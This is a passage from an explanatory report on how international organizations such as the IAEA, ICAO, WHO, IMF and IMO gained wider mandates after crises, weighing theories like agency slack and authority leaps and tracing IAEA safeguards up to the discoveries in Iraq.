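# How international organizations' mandates grew after crises

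## What a mandate is and how it can legally grow

An international organization is a body that governments set up by treaty to make decisions together on a continuing basis. It has member states, a permanent staff and a founding text, which may be called a charter, constitution, statute or convention. That text defines the organization's purpose and powers. But several well-known organizations now hold powers that their founding texts did not give them, or gave only in outline. They gained much of that power years later, after a crisis had shown that the original arrangements were too weak.

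Five organizations grew in this way. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) sets standards for international flight, and the International Maritime Organization (IMO) does the same for ships. The World Health Organization (WHO) coordinates the response to epidemics, among other tasks. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) lends to countries in financial trouble and reviews all its members' economic policies. Anyone who proposes founding a small international body for artificial intelligence now and strengthening it later is counting on such growth being possible again.

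### Mandate, authority, and who holds it

A mandate is the set of tasks an organization may carry out and the powers it may use. The founding text sets the initial mandate, which later treaties and decisions can expand or narrow. An organization may have a broad task but limited powers. The *Constitution of the World Health Organization* (1946) defines WHO's objective as "the attainment by all peoples of the highest possible level of health", but allows the organization to adopt regulations on only five listed subjects.

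Authority is the recognised right to decide or demand something that member states treat as binding or as hard to refuse. *International Authority* (2017), by Liesbet Hooghe, Gary Marks and their colleagues, measures the authority of 76 organizations between 1950 and 2010 and uses a stricter definition. It says authority exists only where states recognise an obligation to obey, and it counts only obligations that rest on written rules. It also distinguishes authority from sovereignty, because a state that is free to leave an organization can still be under its authority while it stays.

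The looser phrase "hard to refuse" is worth keeping because international organizations can influence countries that have no legal duty to comply. The IAEA cannot order a country to accept a safety review of its nuclear plants. But Hibbs (2017) points out in *Why Does the IAEA Do What It Does?* that if a government declines a review, its public may think there is something to hide.

An international organization exercises authority through its governing bodies and its secretariat. Member states make decisions in the governing bodies, such as an assembly, board or council. The secretariat is the permanent staff, led by a director general or secretary general. At the IAEA, for example, every member state has one vote in the General Conference, which meets annually. A smaller Board of Governors runs most business between those meetings, and the Director General works under the Board's control.

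Political scientists distinguish pooled from delegated authority, though Abbott and Biersteker (2024) complain in *Soft Pooling* that scholars often conflate the two. States pool authority when they decide jointly under rules that allow a majority to outvote a minority. They delegate authority when they hand a task or a decision to an independent body, usually the secretariat. Hooghe and Marks (2014), in *Delegation and pooling in international organizations*, use the IMO to show the difference. Its Assembly and Council vote by simple majority, which puts the IMO in the top tenth of their sample for pooling, but its staff of about 300 mostly supports committees of government experts. The Andean Community, a bloc of South American countries, is close to the reverse. Its secretariat drafts legislation and can take a member state to the bloc's court, but each state keeps a veto over final decisions.

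Across the 72 organizations that Hooghe and Marks scored for 2010, delegation and pooling were almost entirely unrelated (a correlation of 0.02). The scores cover a single year, so they cannot show how any one organization changed over time. But they do make "the organization became stronger" ambiguous, since it could refer to more delegation, more pooling or both. A state that delegates risks staff pursuing their own agenda, while a state that pools risks losing a vote on something it cares about. Many arrangements mix the two. Under the IAEA's Statute, staff inspectors gather evidence and report a violation to the Director General, who must pass the report to the Board. The states on the Board then vote on whether the inspected state has broken its undertakings.

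### What the founders wrote

| Organization | Text agreed / in force | Original purpose | Provision that limited or allowed growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| IAEA | 1956 / 1957 | Spread peaceful nuclear energy; keep the agency's help out of military use | Articles III and XII: strong inspection rights, but only over the agency's own projects or where states request safeguards |
| ICAO | 1944 / 1947 | Safe and orderly growth of international civil aviation | Article 37: open-ended list of subjects for standards. Article 38: states may depart from a standard if they give notice. Article 54: Council adopts standards and reports infractions |
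| WHO | 1946 / 1948 | Highest possible level of health for all peoples | Articles 21 and 22: regulations on five subjects, with a right to opt out |
| IMF | 1944 / 1945 | Monetary cooperation and stable exchange rates | Article IV: fixed currency values at first; since 1978, oversight of exchange rate policies |
| IMO | 1948 / 1958 | Cooperation on technical shipping matters; an end to discrimination in shipping | Article 2: functions "consultative and advisory" only, until an amendment deleted the phrase in 1984 |

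The IAEA's powers were weaker in practice than on paper. Safeguards are the agency's accounting, inspection and analysis to check that nuclear material stays in peaceful use. Article XII gives inspectors "access at all times to all places and data", but only for agency projects and for arrangements where the parties have asked for safeguards. The early rules assumed that the agency would supply much of the world's nuclear assistance, but countries mostly got that help directly from one another, according to *IAEA safeguards*, a history by Grumm, a former head of the department. In 1959 the safeguards division had five professionals and two secretaries, but no inspectors and no facilities to inspect. The first inspection took place in 1962, at a research reactor in Norway.

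ICAO's founding treaty, the Chicago Convention, left room for its mandate to grow. Article 37 lists eleven subjects for international standards, from log books to accident investigation, and adds any other matters of safety, regularity and efficiency "as may from time to time appear appropriate" (United Nations Treaty Series, 1948). Article 54 also requires the Council, ICAO's smaller governing body, to report any breach of the convention to the member states. The Council therefore had the power to name offenders from the start, however it chose to use it.

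Member states can hold an organization to a narrower mandate than its treaty gives it, as they did with the IMO. The 1948 convention contained ambitious language about discrimination and "unfair restrictive practices" in shipping, but did not mention pollution. According to IMO's *Convention on the International Maritime Organization*, the treaty took ten years to collect its 21 ratifications. Many governments attached reservations, and several warned that they might withdraw if the new body strayed into commercial questions. By the first Assembly, in January 1959, it was clear that the organization could work only on mainly technical matters. The commercial clauses are still in the convention.

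### Six legal routes

An organization's mandate can grow by six routes, and each has its own obstacle:

- States amend the charter. At the IAEA, ICAO, the WHO and the IMO this takes a two-thirds vote and then ratification by at least two-thirds of the members.
- States add a separate treaty or protocol. It binds only those that join, so the countries of most concern can stay outside.
- States change rules by tacit acceptance, under which a change takes effect on a set date unless enough of them object, or by opt-out, under which it binds every state that does not refuse in time. An earlier treaty must already allow this, and it may do so only for certain subjects.
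- The governing body adds a task under an enabling clause, a broadly worded provision that leaves room for new work. A simple majority may be enough, but such a decision does not normally create a new legal duty for an unwilling state.
- The organization rereads an existing power so that old words cover a new activity. Members can contest the reading, and at the IAEA and the WHO an unsettled dispute goes to the International Court of Justice.
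- The organization acts first, and states come to accept the practice. Until they do, the work depends on money and goodwill that members can withdraw.

Amendment gives the firmest result, but it is very slow, which is discouraging for anyone hoping to use the political mood after a disaster. In May 1984 ICAO's members voted to add a ban on using weapons against civil aircraft in flight to the Chicago Convention, and it came into force in October 1998. A 1991 IMO amendment that merely raised the status of a committee on shipping paperwork took effect in 2008, according to the Centre for International Law's *1948 Convention on the International Maritime Organization* (1948). The WHO's members adopted a change to Article 7 of their constitution in 1965, and an edition that includes amendments up to 2005 still lists it as not in force. Even at the IMF, where votes follow financial weight, a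 reform of December 2010 took effect only in January 2016, according to the title page of the IMF's *Articles of Agreement* (2020). ICAO can press slow members to ratify, because its Assembly can decide that a state which fails to do so within a set period ceases to be a member.

Tacit acceptance works very differently, because it treats a state's silence as consent. Under Article 90 of the Chicago Convention, two-thirds of the ICAO Council can adopt an annex of technical standards, which takes effect within about three months unless a majority of all member states registers disapproval. A state that cannot or will not comply with a standard must notify ICAO of the difference, and ICAO tells the other states. WHO regulations bind every member except those that reject them or enter reservations within the stated period. The IMO adopted tacit acceptance for its technical rules in 1972, long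 after its founding.

Enabling clauses are common, and the WHO has several. Its listed functions end with a general power to take "all necessary action" towards its objective. The Health Assembly, in which all members sit, may take any other appropriate action. The Executive Board may order emergency measures and authorise the Director-General to fight an epidemic, within the organization's existing functions and budget. These powers are broad, but they mostly concern what the WHO itself may do, and they do not oblige a government to open a laboratory or hand over data.

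Reinterpretation is harder to identify, because an organization seldom announces that it now reads an old text differently. A mild example is the IMF's Article IV, which obliges the Fund to monitor its members' exchange rate policies. In a 2006 paper, the IMF set out what that obligation involves. When a judgement depends on a member's motives, the Fund makes its own assessment instead of relying only on the member's account.

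The clearest example of an organization's practice going beyond its founding text is the IAEA's work on nuclear security, which means protecting nuclear and radioactive material against theft and sabotage. The IAEA's Statute contains no mandate for this work, as Hibbs notes, but the agency still built up review missions, training, databases and guidance. Support grew in response to nuclear smuggling after the Soviet collapse, and again after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Many developing countries resisted the expansion, and Hibbs considers the lack of legal obligations a continuing weakness.

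The routes also combine. The biggest early expansion of the IAEA's mandate needed no change to its Statute, because Article III already allowed the agency to apply safeguards, "at the request of a State, to any of that State's activities" in atomic energy. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since March 1970, made that request a duty for each member without nuclear weapons. The Board then approved INFCIRC/153, a model text for the comprehensive safeguards agreements that cover all nuclear material in such a state. The Additional Protocol of 1997, which gives inspectors more information and wider access, is a further optional agreement of the same sort. According to Grumm, the agency carried out 172 inspections in 1970 and 2,050 in 1986. Grumm traces the shift to industrial countries that were building up nuclear programmes without the foreign supplies to which the old safeguards applied,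 and does not mention any one accident or scandal. Because mandates can grow without a crisis, it is harder to attribute growth to a crisis when it follows one.

### Five dimensions of growth

Existing measures of authority focus on who decides. *International Authority* scores the composition, voting rules and role of each body in six areas, including policy making, the budget and the suspension of members. An older approach, legalization, measures how binding and precise the rules are, and whether third parties apply them. Scores under either approach would change little if inspectors gained entry to more buildings under the same voting rules. Five dimensions capture more of what changes after a crisis: the subjects covered, how binding the duty is, access to places and data, how public the findings are, and the consequences for non-compliance.

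A mandate can grow to cover new subjects, as the IMO's did when marine pollution was added to its purposes. Mandates also differ in how strongly they let an organization bind its members. The WHO can issue recommendations, which members may ignore, or regulations, which bind any member that does not reject them. An ICAO standard is somewhere between the two, since a state may depart from it but has to say so.

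The founding texts of the IAEA and the WHO differ on access. IAEA inspectors may enter facilities, within the limits of an agreement. The WHO has to work mainly from what governments report, and its Director-General needs a government's agreement even to deal directly with that government's health departments.

ICAO's Council reports breaches to the member states, whereas the IAEA's Board must also report them to the United Nations Security Council and General Assembly. The IAEA can also cut off assistance, ask for materials back and suspend a persistent offender's membership rights. Article 69 of the Chicago Convention is much weaker. If ICAO's Council finds a country's airports inadequate, it may recommend improvements, but under the article's express terms a country that ignores the advice commits no infraction.

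A mandate can come to cover more while binding each member less tightly, as the IMF's did in the 1970s. Under the original Article IV, members kept their currencies at fixed par values. They could propose a change only to correct a "fundamental disequilibrium", and only after consulting the Fund. (The current *Articles of Agreement of the International Monetary Fund* keep similar wording for any currency that has a par value again.) The fixed-rate system broke down early in the decade, and members rewrote the article with effect from 1978. Under the amended text, each country may choose its own exchange arrangements, and it keeps that right even if an 85 percent majority sets up a general system. In return, the Fund oversees the international monetary system and must exercise "firm surveillance" over every member's exchange rate policies.

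## Why crises expand mandates: the competing explanations

The collapse of fixed exchange rates left the IMF's members little choice but to rewrite Article IV, because the old text described a system that no longer existed. Most crises do not force such a change. An epidemic or a terrorist attack may show that an organization is too weak, but governments can still leave it weak. Political scientists disagree about why governments sometimes let its mandate grow instead. Some emphasize the organization's own staff, some the most powerful states, and others the shock itself, which can break a deadlock that has lasted for years.

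### Principal-agent theory

Principal-agent theory came to the study of international organizations from economics and domestic politics. It treats an organization as the agent of its member states, the principals. In *Delegation under anarchy*, the opening chapter of a 2006 book, Hawkins, Lake and colleagues stress that principals can take back the authority they delegate. Because the agent has its own interests and supervising it costs money, some of what it does will be "agency slack", meaning independent action that the principals do not want. Staff may do too little work (shirking) or steer policy towards their own preferences (slippage).

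Slack can enlarge a mandate step by step. Drafters cannot foresee every situation, so the founding treaty leaves gaps. Staff know more than governments about their specialised work, and governments find it hard to tell whether staff or outside events caused a bad result. Staff can therefore stretch an ambiguous clause for as long as states lack the means or the unity to punish them. This is usually called mission creep, which Kreuder-Sonnen (2019), in *International authority and the emergency problematique*, describes as slow, incremental and barely noticed.

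A crisis has no special role in that chain, though it may add confusion. The theory also covers why states delegate in the first place. Hawkins and colleagues argue that delegation becomes more likely as its benefits rise, and less likely when states want different things or when voting rules do not match the distribution of power. A disaster can raise those benefits, so the theory can explain an open and deliberate grant of new powers, provided that the disaster leaves governments wanting roughly the same thing.

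Heldt, Mello and colleagues (2022), in *When Do International Organizations Engage in Agency Slack?*, compared 16 United Nations institutions. Because slack is hard to observe, they inferred it when states hired an outside evaluator, set up a monitoring committee, or cut the budget or staff. Slack was associated with staffing rules that favour the secretariat, combined with either wide access for third parties or both extensive delegation and a vague mandate. The broad charter wording that lets an organization take on new tasks may therefore also encourage behaviour that states later punish.

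The measure has limits, some of which Heldt and colleagues acknowledge. States may cut a budget for unrelated reasons, and they do not punish all slack. The measure also misses growth that governments were happy with.

### Bureaucratic culture

In Kreuder-Sonnen's summary, Michael Barnett and Martha Finnemore's *Rules for the World* (2004) explains mandate growth less by gaps in the contract than by how staff think. Governments defer to international secretariats because they regard them as expert and impartial. Secretariat staff work by routine and come to share a view of what counts as a problem. They then tend to define problems and solutions "in ways that favor or even require expanded action" by their own organization.

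This can happen even when everyone acts in good faith. An epidemiologist who studies a new disease and concludes that the world needs more disease surveillance may well be right. If the theory is correct, new tasks should extend what the staff already do, and they should accumulate in quiet years as well as after disasters. The IAEA's nuclear security work fits the theory only in part, because support for it grew after particular shocks.

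### Shocks and short windows

Punctuated equilibrium theory holds that institutions mostly stay as they are, because blocking a change is easier than making one, until a shock disrupts the arrangement. Public policy scholars call such a shock a focusing event when it makes a neglected problem suddenly visible to politicians and the public. Debre and Dijkstra (2021), in *COVID‐19 and Policy Responses by International Organizations*, stress that the opportunity for change is brief. Choices made in the first months can set an organization on a new path because later decisions build on them, so an organization that does nothing in those months has little to build on.

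The policy-window theory explains when mandates expand better than it explains what is added to them. The additions depend a lot on which proposals are already under discussion when a crisis begins. The WHO's secretariat, for instance, had been promoting new health regulations for years before SARS broke out.

### State power

Another explanation is that a few strong governments are the main actors and use the organization as their instrument. A crisis frightens a powerful state into passing new laws at home. It then wants other countries to adopt the same laws, because gaps in theirs could hurt it and it would not have to change its own any further. Persuading each government separately would take years. A binding decision by an international organization is quicker, and weaker states find it hard to object soon after the crisis.

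This account predicts that the new international rules will resemble the strong state's own, that other states will have to do the adjusting, and that the new powers will last for as long as the strong state wants them to. The last prediction turns out to be a weak point of the account.

### Authority leaps

In recent crises, several organizations expanded their powers abruptly and openly, often with the support of their strongest members. Kreuder-Sonnen objects that mission creep, whether it comes from slack or from culture, cannot describe this. Kreuder-Sonnen calls such an expansion an authority leap and models it on the emergency powers of national governments.

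In a leap, an executive body gains discretion horizontally, by taking over other bodies' functions, and vertically, by overriding the rights of the states or individuals subject to its rules. It also justifies the change as necessary, openly or by implication. Once people accept that a threat is existential, they start to see objections about procedure as distractions.

National constitutions almost always contain rules for emergencies, while the charters of international organizations hardly ever do. Leaps are therefore mostly informal, and officials have good reason to deny that they are doing anything legally unusual. International organizations also have no police force and depend on states to go along with them. Kreuder-Sonnen concludes that a leap requires at least the silent consent of the most powerful members. Powerful states initiated the leaps in the two cases below, but the WHO's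 secretariat initiated the one during the SARS outbreak of 2003.

#### Resolution 1373

The United Nations Security Council has fifteen members, including five permanent members with a veto. Under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, it can bind every UN member when it finds a threat to peace. Before 2001, the general understanding was that it could use this power only in specific situations, such as a particular war. Less than three weeks after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and without public debate, the Council adopted Resolution 1373. The resolution declared international terrorism as such to be a threat to peace and obliged all states to criminalise support for terrorists, freeze their funds, tighten border controls and share intelligence. These duties closely resembled legislation because they had no end date and were not limited to any one situation.

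The resolution drew on a 1999 convention against terrorist financing, which only a minority of states had ratified by September 2001. Governments had been free to decide whether to join the convention, and the Council removed that choice. In Kreuder-Sonnen's terms, the Council expanded its authority horizontally, from enforcing rules to making them, and vertically, by overriding states' right to refuse a treaty. Several international lawyers concluded that the Council had exceeded its powers, but the permanent members always maintained that the Charter covered their actions.

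The United States drafted most of the text, with some British help, and in effect exported its own counter-terrorism law, so it had nothing to adjust. Weaker Western democracies had to tighten their security laws, and governments in some smaller developing countries used the new duties against domestic opponents. The deputy ambassador of Colombia, which then held a temporary seat on the Council, later described the mood: "Who would dare to say anything in that moment?"

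All of this fits the state-power account very well. It also fits the idea of a short window, and this case alone is not enough to distinguish the two explanations. Slack explains almost nothing here, because the Council is made up of governments and no secretariat was escaping their control.

#### The Troika and the European Central Bank

From 2010, several eurozone countries were close to default. The other eurozone governments set up rescue funds, including the European Stability Mechanism, and attached strict conditions to the loans. The European Commission, the European Central Bank (ECB) and the IMF, known together as the Troika, negotiated and monitored those conditions. Greece, Portugal and Ireland received detailed lists of reforms to health care, education and labour law, which none of them could seriously refuse. In 2015, as a condition of its third loan package, Greece had to let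 the Troika review and potentially veto any law on economic or financial matters.

The ECB went furthest beyond its ordinary task, which was to keep prices stable. The EU treaties forbid it to lend to governments or to buy debt directly from them. In 2010 it nevertheless launched a programme to buy government bonds, and in 2012 it announced another, called Outright Monetary Transactions, for eurozone governments in distress. Both programmes covered bonds that investors already held, so their legality was open to argument. But Kreuder-Sonnen argues that the bank had become a lender of last resort to states, a role the treaties were meant to deny it. Its president, Mario Draghi, promised to do "whatever it takes" to preserve the euro. The bank had to act visibly to calm markets, so this was not a gradual, unnoticed expansion.

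Debtor and creditor governments both supported Outright Monetary Transactions, as Heupel, Koenig-Archibugi and colleagues noted in *Emergency Politics After Globalization* (2021), so the ECB was not escaping their control either. Germany's representatives on the ECB's governing council opposed the bond purchases, but they spoke for the independent Bundesbank. The German government was reluctant at first and then supportive. Kreuder-Sonnen describes the Troika's role as an informal delegation by the creditor states, led by Germany. Those states may also have benefited from shifting some of the blame to a bank that appeared apolitical.

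The IMF's role here is a weaker example of a leap in mandate, because the IMF already routinely lent on conditions. The combination of institutions and the depth of the demands were mostly what was new.

### Ratchet and rollback

After an organization takes emergency powers, they may become permanent (the ratchet) or states may cut them back (rollback). Kreuder-Sonnen's article gives several reasons to expect the ratchet. Strong states had to consent to the powers, so there are usually strong states to defend them afterwards. Where repeal needs unanimity or a large majority, a small group can block it. International law changes easily through practice, and international courts are fragmented, often lack compulsory jurisdiction and tend to defer to political pressure. Each use of a power also sets a precedent for the next.

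In 2004, the Security Council relied on its own precedent to adopt Resolution 1540, which obliged all states to keep weapons of mass destruction away from terrorists and other non-state groups. Brazil, India, Pakistan and many other countries objected that the Charter gave the Council no power to legislate, and they won a few changes of wording. In 2014, the Council imposed similar duties concerning foreign fighters, and hardly anyone outside universities criticized it. European governments agreed a treaty amendment in 2011 to allow the European Stability Mechanism. An Irish member of parliament challenged the fund, and the EU's Court of Justice upheld it in 2012.

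If power and precedent explained everything, rollback would be rare. Kreuder-Sonnen's 2019 book tries to explain why rollback happens at all, and he summarizes the argument in *International Organizations' Emergency Powers*, published by E-International Relations. After 2001 the Security Council also kept blacklists of terrorism suspects, who faced severe sanctions and had no legal remedy. The United States and most other permanent members wanted to keep both the blacklists and the new law-making power. They kept the law-making power but had to make concessions on the blacklists after the EU's Court of Justice, in its 2008 Kadi ruling, struck down the European measures that put them into effect.

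Since the strongest states wanted the same outcome both times, Kreuder-Sonnen argues, power cannot explain the difference. His answer is proportionality. A new power lasts if its defenders can convince other states and the wider public that it is proportionate, and whether they succeed depends on circumstances that neither side fully controls:

- Arguments from necessity work while people still see the crisis as severe and continuing.
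- Arguments that the measures are effective need visible results.
- Complaints about cost carry most weight when the measures interfere with widely recognised rights of individuals.

In 2004 fear of terrorism was still high, and Resolution 1540 restricted only the freedom of states. The dispute over the blacklists peaked between 2006 and 2012, when the fear had receded, and concerned people who could not get a hearing. Kreuder-Sonnen sees a similar contrast at the WHO, whose members legalised many of its SARS measures but restricted its authority after swine flu.

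The theory carries some risk of circular reasoning, because the easiest way to tell that an argument was convincing is to see that it won. Tying the theory to outside conditions reduces this risk but doesn't remove it. A court's real power over the blacklists may also explain much of what happened to them, since most organizations face no such court. But the same court upheld the euro rescue fund during a crisis and struck down the blacklist measures seven years after the attacks, which is at least consistent with the view that a fading sense of danger matters.

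Resolution 1540 gained acceptance partly through argument and partly because, as Heupel and colleagues describe, the committee that oversees it made the new duties look ordinary. It linked its work to established non-proliferation bodies and copied reporting procedures that states already knew from human rights treaties. The Council also refrained from punishing governments that deliberately failed to comply, which gave potential opponents less to complain about but left enforcement weak. Heupel and colleagues warn against overstating the change, since states accepted law-making by the Council on only a few subjects.

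One expansion of emergency powers can encourage another, a pattern that Hanrieder and Kreuder-Sonnen (2014) call the emergency trap in *WHO decides on the exception?*. Once an organization has emergency powers, its leaders face fewer obstacles to declaring the next emergency and have more reason to do so. On their account, the powers that the WHO gained after SARS helped lead it to declare the 2009 swine flu outbreak a global emergency. If an emergency later looks exaggerated, the organization may lose some of its gains in the backlash.

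In *Christian Kreuder-Sonnen. 2019. Emergency Powers of International Organizations* (2020), a review of Kreuder-Sonnen's book, Vabulas argues that a power that survives a crisis may simply be a reform, adopted because the normal procedures had proved inadequate. Vabulas adds that the theory could amount to saying that small changes last and massive ones do not. The consent of powerful states may also matter more than the rhetoric. The first objection seems the most serious for organizations like the WHO or the IAEA, where governments often changed the rules by formal vote. In such cases the main question is why governments agreed, which the language of emergency powers does little to explain.

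### Evidence from larger samples

Kreuder-Sonnen's article examines three cases, and the organization expanded its powers in each. He says it is still unclear when organizations make such leaps, and that many cross-border crises did not lead to one. Studies of larger samples can help answer this question, although they measure different things.

Debre and Dijkstra studied 75 organizations during the first wave of COVID-19, from March to June 2020. They searched each organization's website and scored its response from 0 (nothing) to 5 (new tasks and new instruments). Only 18 took on new tasks or created new instruments. Another 35 used their existing tools, and 22 issued statements at most. The EU agreed to borrow jointly, and the IMF created a new short-term lending line. The World Trade Organization offered little more than updated trade statistics.

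The size of the secretariat was one of the best predictors. An organization with ten times the staff had a 1.6 times higher probability of responding in some way. Organizations with broad purposes were also more likely to expand than those with a single task. The overall scores for delegation and pooling made no significant difference, although there was weak evidence (at the 10 percent level) that authority to set the policy agenda helped. It also did not matter whether the United States and China were both members.

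Those results favour the theories that put staff at the centre, but they do not distinguish between slack and bureaucratic culture, since a large secretariat helps under either explanation. They are weaker evidence against the state-power account than they appear, because joint US-Chinese membership is a crude measure of rivalry, and many governing bodies barely met in those months and could not have blocked much. A large staff may also just post more on its organization's website. The biggest limitation is that starting a new programme in May 2020 did not in itself expand an organization's mandate.

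However, *Good Crises Wasted?* by Heerma van Voss and Lenz finds that core budgets and staff grew more slowly after crises. The paper covers three global organizations that manage risks in health, finance and nuclear safety, from their founding to 2020. The slowdown was greatest about three to five years after a crisis, when annual budget growth was one to two percentage points lower, a large drop by historical standards. The paper also finds that between 1990 and 2020, rich countries hit by severe epidemics sharply raised their voluntary WHO contributions, which they could earmark for purposes of their choosing, but the increase faded after roughly two years.

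Three organizations are a small sample, and a budget is not the same as a mandate, because governments can grant wider powers and withhold the money to use them. Still, the two studies are worrying when read together. If organizations need a large staff to exploit a crisis, and their staffs grow more slowly after crises, then each crisis may leave them less ready for the next one.

Governments can also give new tasks to informal bodies instead of formal organizations. The Loop's *Is global governance fit for crisis?* compares the 2008 financial crisis with COVID-19 and attributes the successful response in 2008 to a mix of established and flexible institutions. The IMF supplied emergency finance, but the G20, an informal forum of large economies with no founding treaty, in effect became the crisis committee. A study of formal organizations alone would miss that kind of growth.

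A closer test would match the dates of crises with the yearly scores in *International Authority*, which now run from 1950 to 2019. Even this would miss wider access for inspectors. For changes of that sort, there is no substitute for following individual organizations through a crisis and asking which of these predictions hold:

- If slack drives growth, the changes will be small and hard for governments to see, and governments that discover them will respond with closer monitoring or cuts.
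- If states are deliberately delegating more, they will grant the powers openly, and only after the crisis has brought their preferences closer together.
- Under the bureaucratic-culture theory, new tasks will resemble the staff's existing work and will keep arriving when there is no crisis.
- If the short window matters most, the decisive commitments will come within months of the shock and will draw on proposals written before it. Reform will stall once attention moves on, even if the problem remains.
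- If state power decides, the new rules will look like those of a strong state, the costs will fall mainly on others, and that state's opposition will be enough to stop or reverse the change.
- An authority leap will show an organization acting first, openly and in the name of necessity, with legal approval coming later or not at all. If the proportionality theory is right, states will cut the power back once the danger seems to have passed or the measures seem excessive, even where the strongest members want to keep it.

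## Adding an optional agreement to existing powers: IAEA safeguards after Iraq

The IAEA's safeguards staff grew from seven people in 1959 to about 440 in 1986, including 190 inspectors. By then, according to Grumm, safeguards took 35 percent of the agency's budget. Then the 1991 Gulf War exposed a nuclear weapons programme in Iraq, part of it on a site the agency had been inspecting. Over the next six years, member states strengthened the agency but put the most important new powers into the Additional Protocol, which each country was free to refuse.

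### From single reactors to whole countries

David Fischer, a former assistant director general of the agency, recalled in the IAEA Bulletin (1997) that from the start many governments were outraged by the idea of unknown foreigners walking around their most advanced laboratories. At the 1956 conference on the Statute, the United States persuaded Thailand to propose the clause that lets a state ask for safeguards on its own plants. Fischer and most others present thought this naive because they could not imagine a country that would ask. The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) later required its members without nuclear weapons to make that request.

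The Board approved the first safeguards rules in 1961 as INFCIRC/26 (short for "information circular"). They covered only reactors producing up to 100 megawatts of heat. The agency needed a country's formal consent to each inspector, although the Statute required only consultation. It had to give at least a week's notice of routine inspections, and inspectors had to travel by routes that the host government chose. The Soviet Union and India opposed even these limited rules.

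The Soviet Union reversed its policy in 1963, which allowed the IAEA to develop a fuller system, INFCIRC/66, between 1965 and 1968. It extended safeguards to reactors of every size, to fuel factories and to reprocessing plants, which separate plutonium from used fuel. Most INFCIRC/66 agreements applied to a particular plant or shipment, so a country could have one reactor under inspection and another that nobody checked. But inspectors could go anywhere in a covered plant, and they could visit larger reactors at any time.

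Under the NPT, industrial countries without nuclear weapons, such as West Germany and Japan, would have to open their whole nuclear industry to inspection. Fischer writes that they now found INFCIRC/66 too flexible because it left too many decisions to the secretariat and allowed too many inspections. They also had to consider running costs and commercial secrets. A committee of member states negotiated a new model agreement between June 1970 and March 1971, and the Board approved it that April as INFCIRC/153.

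In return for wider coverage, the new model gave inspectors less access. It confined routine inspections to "strategic points", which were measuring places within declared facilities that the agency and the state had agreed on. It also lowered the limits on the number of inspections and listed the tasks that inspectors could perform. The countries that would be inspected were the ones that wanted these limits.

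These limits influenced what the agency looked for. Inspectors concentrated on "material unaccounted for", the difference between the amount of material recorded in a plant's books and the amount they could measure. Fischer called this preoccupation "mufomania". Experts spent years arguing over whether the agency could safeguard a large reprocessing plant in Germany or Japan, and gave much less attention to secret plants. The drafters of INFCIRC/153 knew that a state might build a secret plant, but they expected national intelligence services to find it. The agency could then demand a special inspection, which meant access to places or information beyond the routine. Before 1993 it carried out only one special inspection, at the request of a Romanian government that wanted to clear up what its predecessor had done.

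An earlier dispute over Iraq had not changed the safeguards system. In June 1981, Israel bombed the Osirak research reactor near Baghdad and justified the attack by questioning whether safeguards could detect a weapons effort. The agency rejected the accusation, and its Board and General Conference condemned the attack and reaffirmed their confidence in safeguards, as did the UN Security Council and General Assembly. Governments may have found it easier to defend the system than to examine it because the criticism came from the attacker.

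### What the inspectors in Iraq missed

Iraq had a comprehensive safeguards agreement on the INFCIRC/153 model. At its Tuwaitha research centre it declared two research reactors and a fuel laboratory, which the agency inspected. After the war, inspectors discovered that Iraq had separated plutonium, converted uranium and tested enrichment equipment in other buildings at Tuwaitha that they had had no routine right to enter. *Review of the Negotiation of the Model Protocol Additional to the Agreement(s)* (Rosenthal, Saum-Manning and colleagues, 2010), a history written mainly at Brookhaven National Laboratory in the United States, gives these details. Iraq had also built or begun larger plants at sites it never declared, including two that used powerful magnets to enrich uranium.

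Much of this was illegal, since Iraq hid nuclear material it had to report. But the agreement also let Iraq keep a good deal secret. Iraq properly declared the uranium concentrate it bought from Niger and Portugal. It also produced more than 100 tons of its own, but the agency received no information about where or on what scale, because the reporting rules applied only once uranium was pure enough for fuel or enrichment. Several large plants were still under construction, and Iraq had no firm duty to mention them until 180 days before nuclear material arrived. Workshops that made centrifuge parts handled no nuclear material, so the agreement did not cover them. Foreign companies supplied specialised equipment, and their governments did not have to tell the agency.

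Intelligence services did not give the agency usable evidence either. At least one government suspected the magnet plant at Tarmiya before the war, and several were intercepting Iraq's purchases for its centrifuges. Rosenthal and colleagues doubt that an early tip about Tarmiya would have helped much, because the agency would have needed far stronger evidence to justify a special inspection.

### What the agency could change without new law

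On 3 April 1991 the Security Council adopted Resolution 687, which set the terms of the ceasefire and put the IAEA in charge of finding and dismantling Iraq's nuclear weapons programme, with rights of access far beyond those in any safeguards agreement. Inspectors took environmental swipe samples for the first time, wiping surfaces and sending the cloths to laboratories that could analyse single particles for traces of secret nuclear work. They also relied on foreign intelligence, which guided the sixth inspection team to the weapons programme's documents. These powers applied only to a defeated country, but they gave the agency experience with methods it later proposed for all countries.

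Some ideas for stronger safeguards predated the Iraq crisis. Mayhew notes in *Proactive or Reactive* that governments at the 1990 NPT review conference drafted recommendations on safeguards but did not formally adopt them. Mayhew thinks some measures might have gone ahead without Iraq, though Iraq's example greatly accelerated them. In 1991, Hans Blix, the IAEA's Director General, told a US Senate committee that the inspection system needed "sharper teeth", and the secretariat sent the Board its first proposals that autumn.

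In February 1992, ten months after Resolution 687, the Board reaffirmed the agency's right to carry out special inspections but added that it expected them only "on rare occasions". The secretariat had also wanted explicit recognition that it could use information from national intelligence. The Board's text left this out, and Germany and Belgium said openly that they were disappointed. France read the text as covering any information the Director General had.

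Under the second decision, states had to provide design information for a new plant as soon as they decided to build it, instead of 180 days before nuclear material arrived. The old deadline was in the subsidiary arrangements, the technical documents that spell out how each safeguards agreement works in practice, and not in INFCIRC/153 itself. The Board could therefore call on states to change the deadline without reopening the agreements, though each state still had to accept the new wording.

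A plan to track trade met more resistance. In January 1992 the secretariat proposed that states report their production, exports and imports of nuclear material and their trade in sensitive equipment. Inspectors would then check that the equipment had reached a declared facility and stayed there. Canada, Russia and the United States doubted that such checks were worth the cost. Developing countries objected to a reporting list based on that of the Nuclear Suppliers Group, a club of exporting countries to which they did not belong. In February 1993 the Board endorsed a voluntary scheme that covered exports and imports of nuclear material but only exports of equipment, with no routine checks. The Board adopted the suppliers' list "for reasons of convenience only" and kept control over later changes to it. Pierre Goldschmidt, then the agency's head of safeguards, reported in the IAEA Bulletin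 (1999) that 52 states were taking part by late 1999.

### North Korea refuses a special inspection

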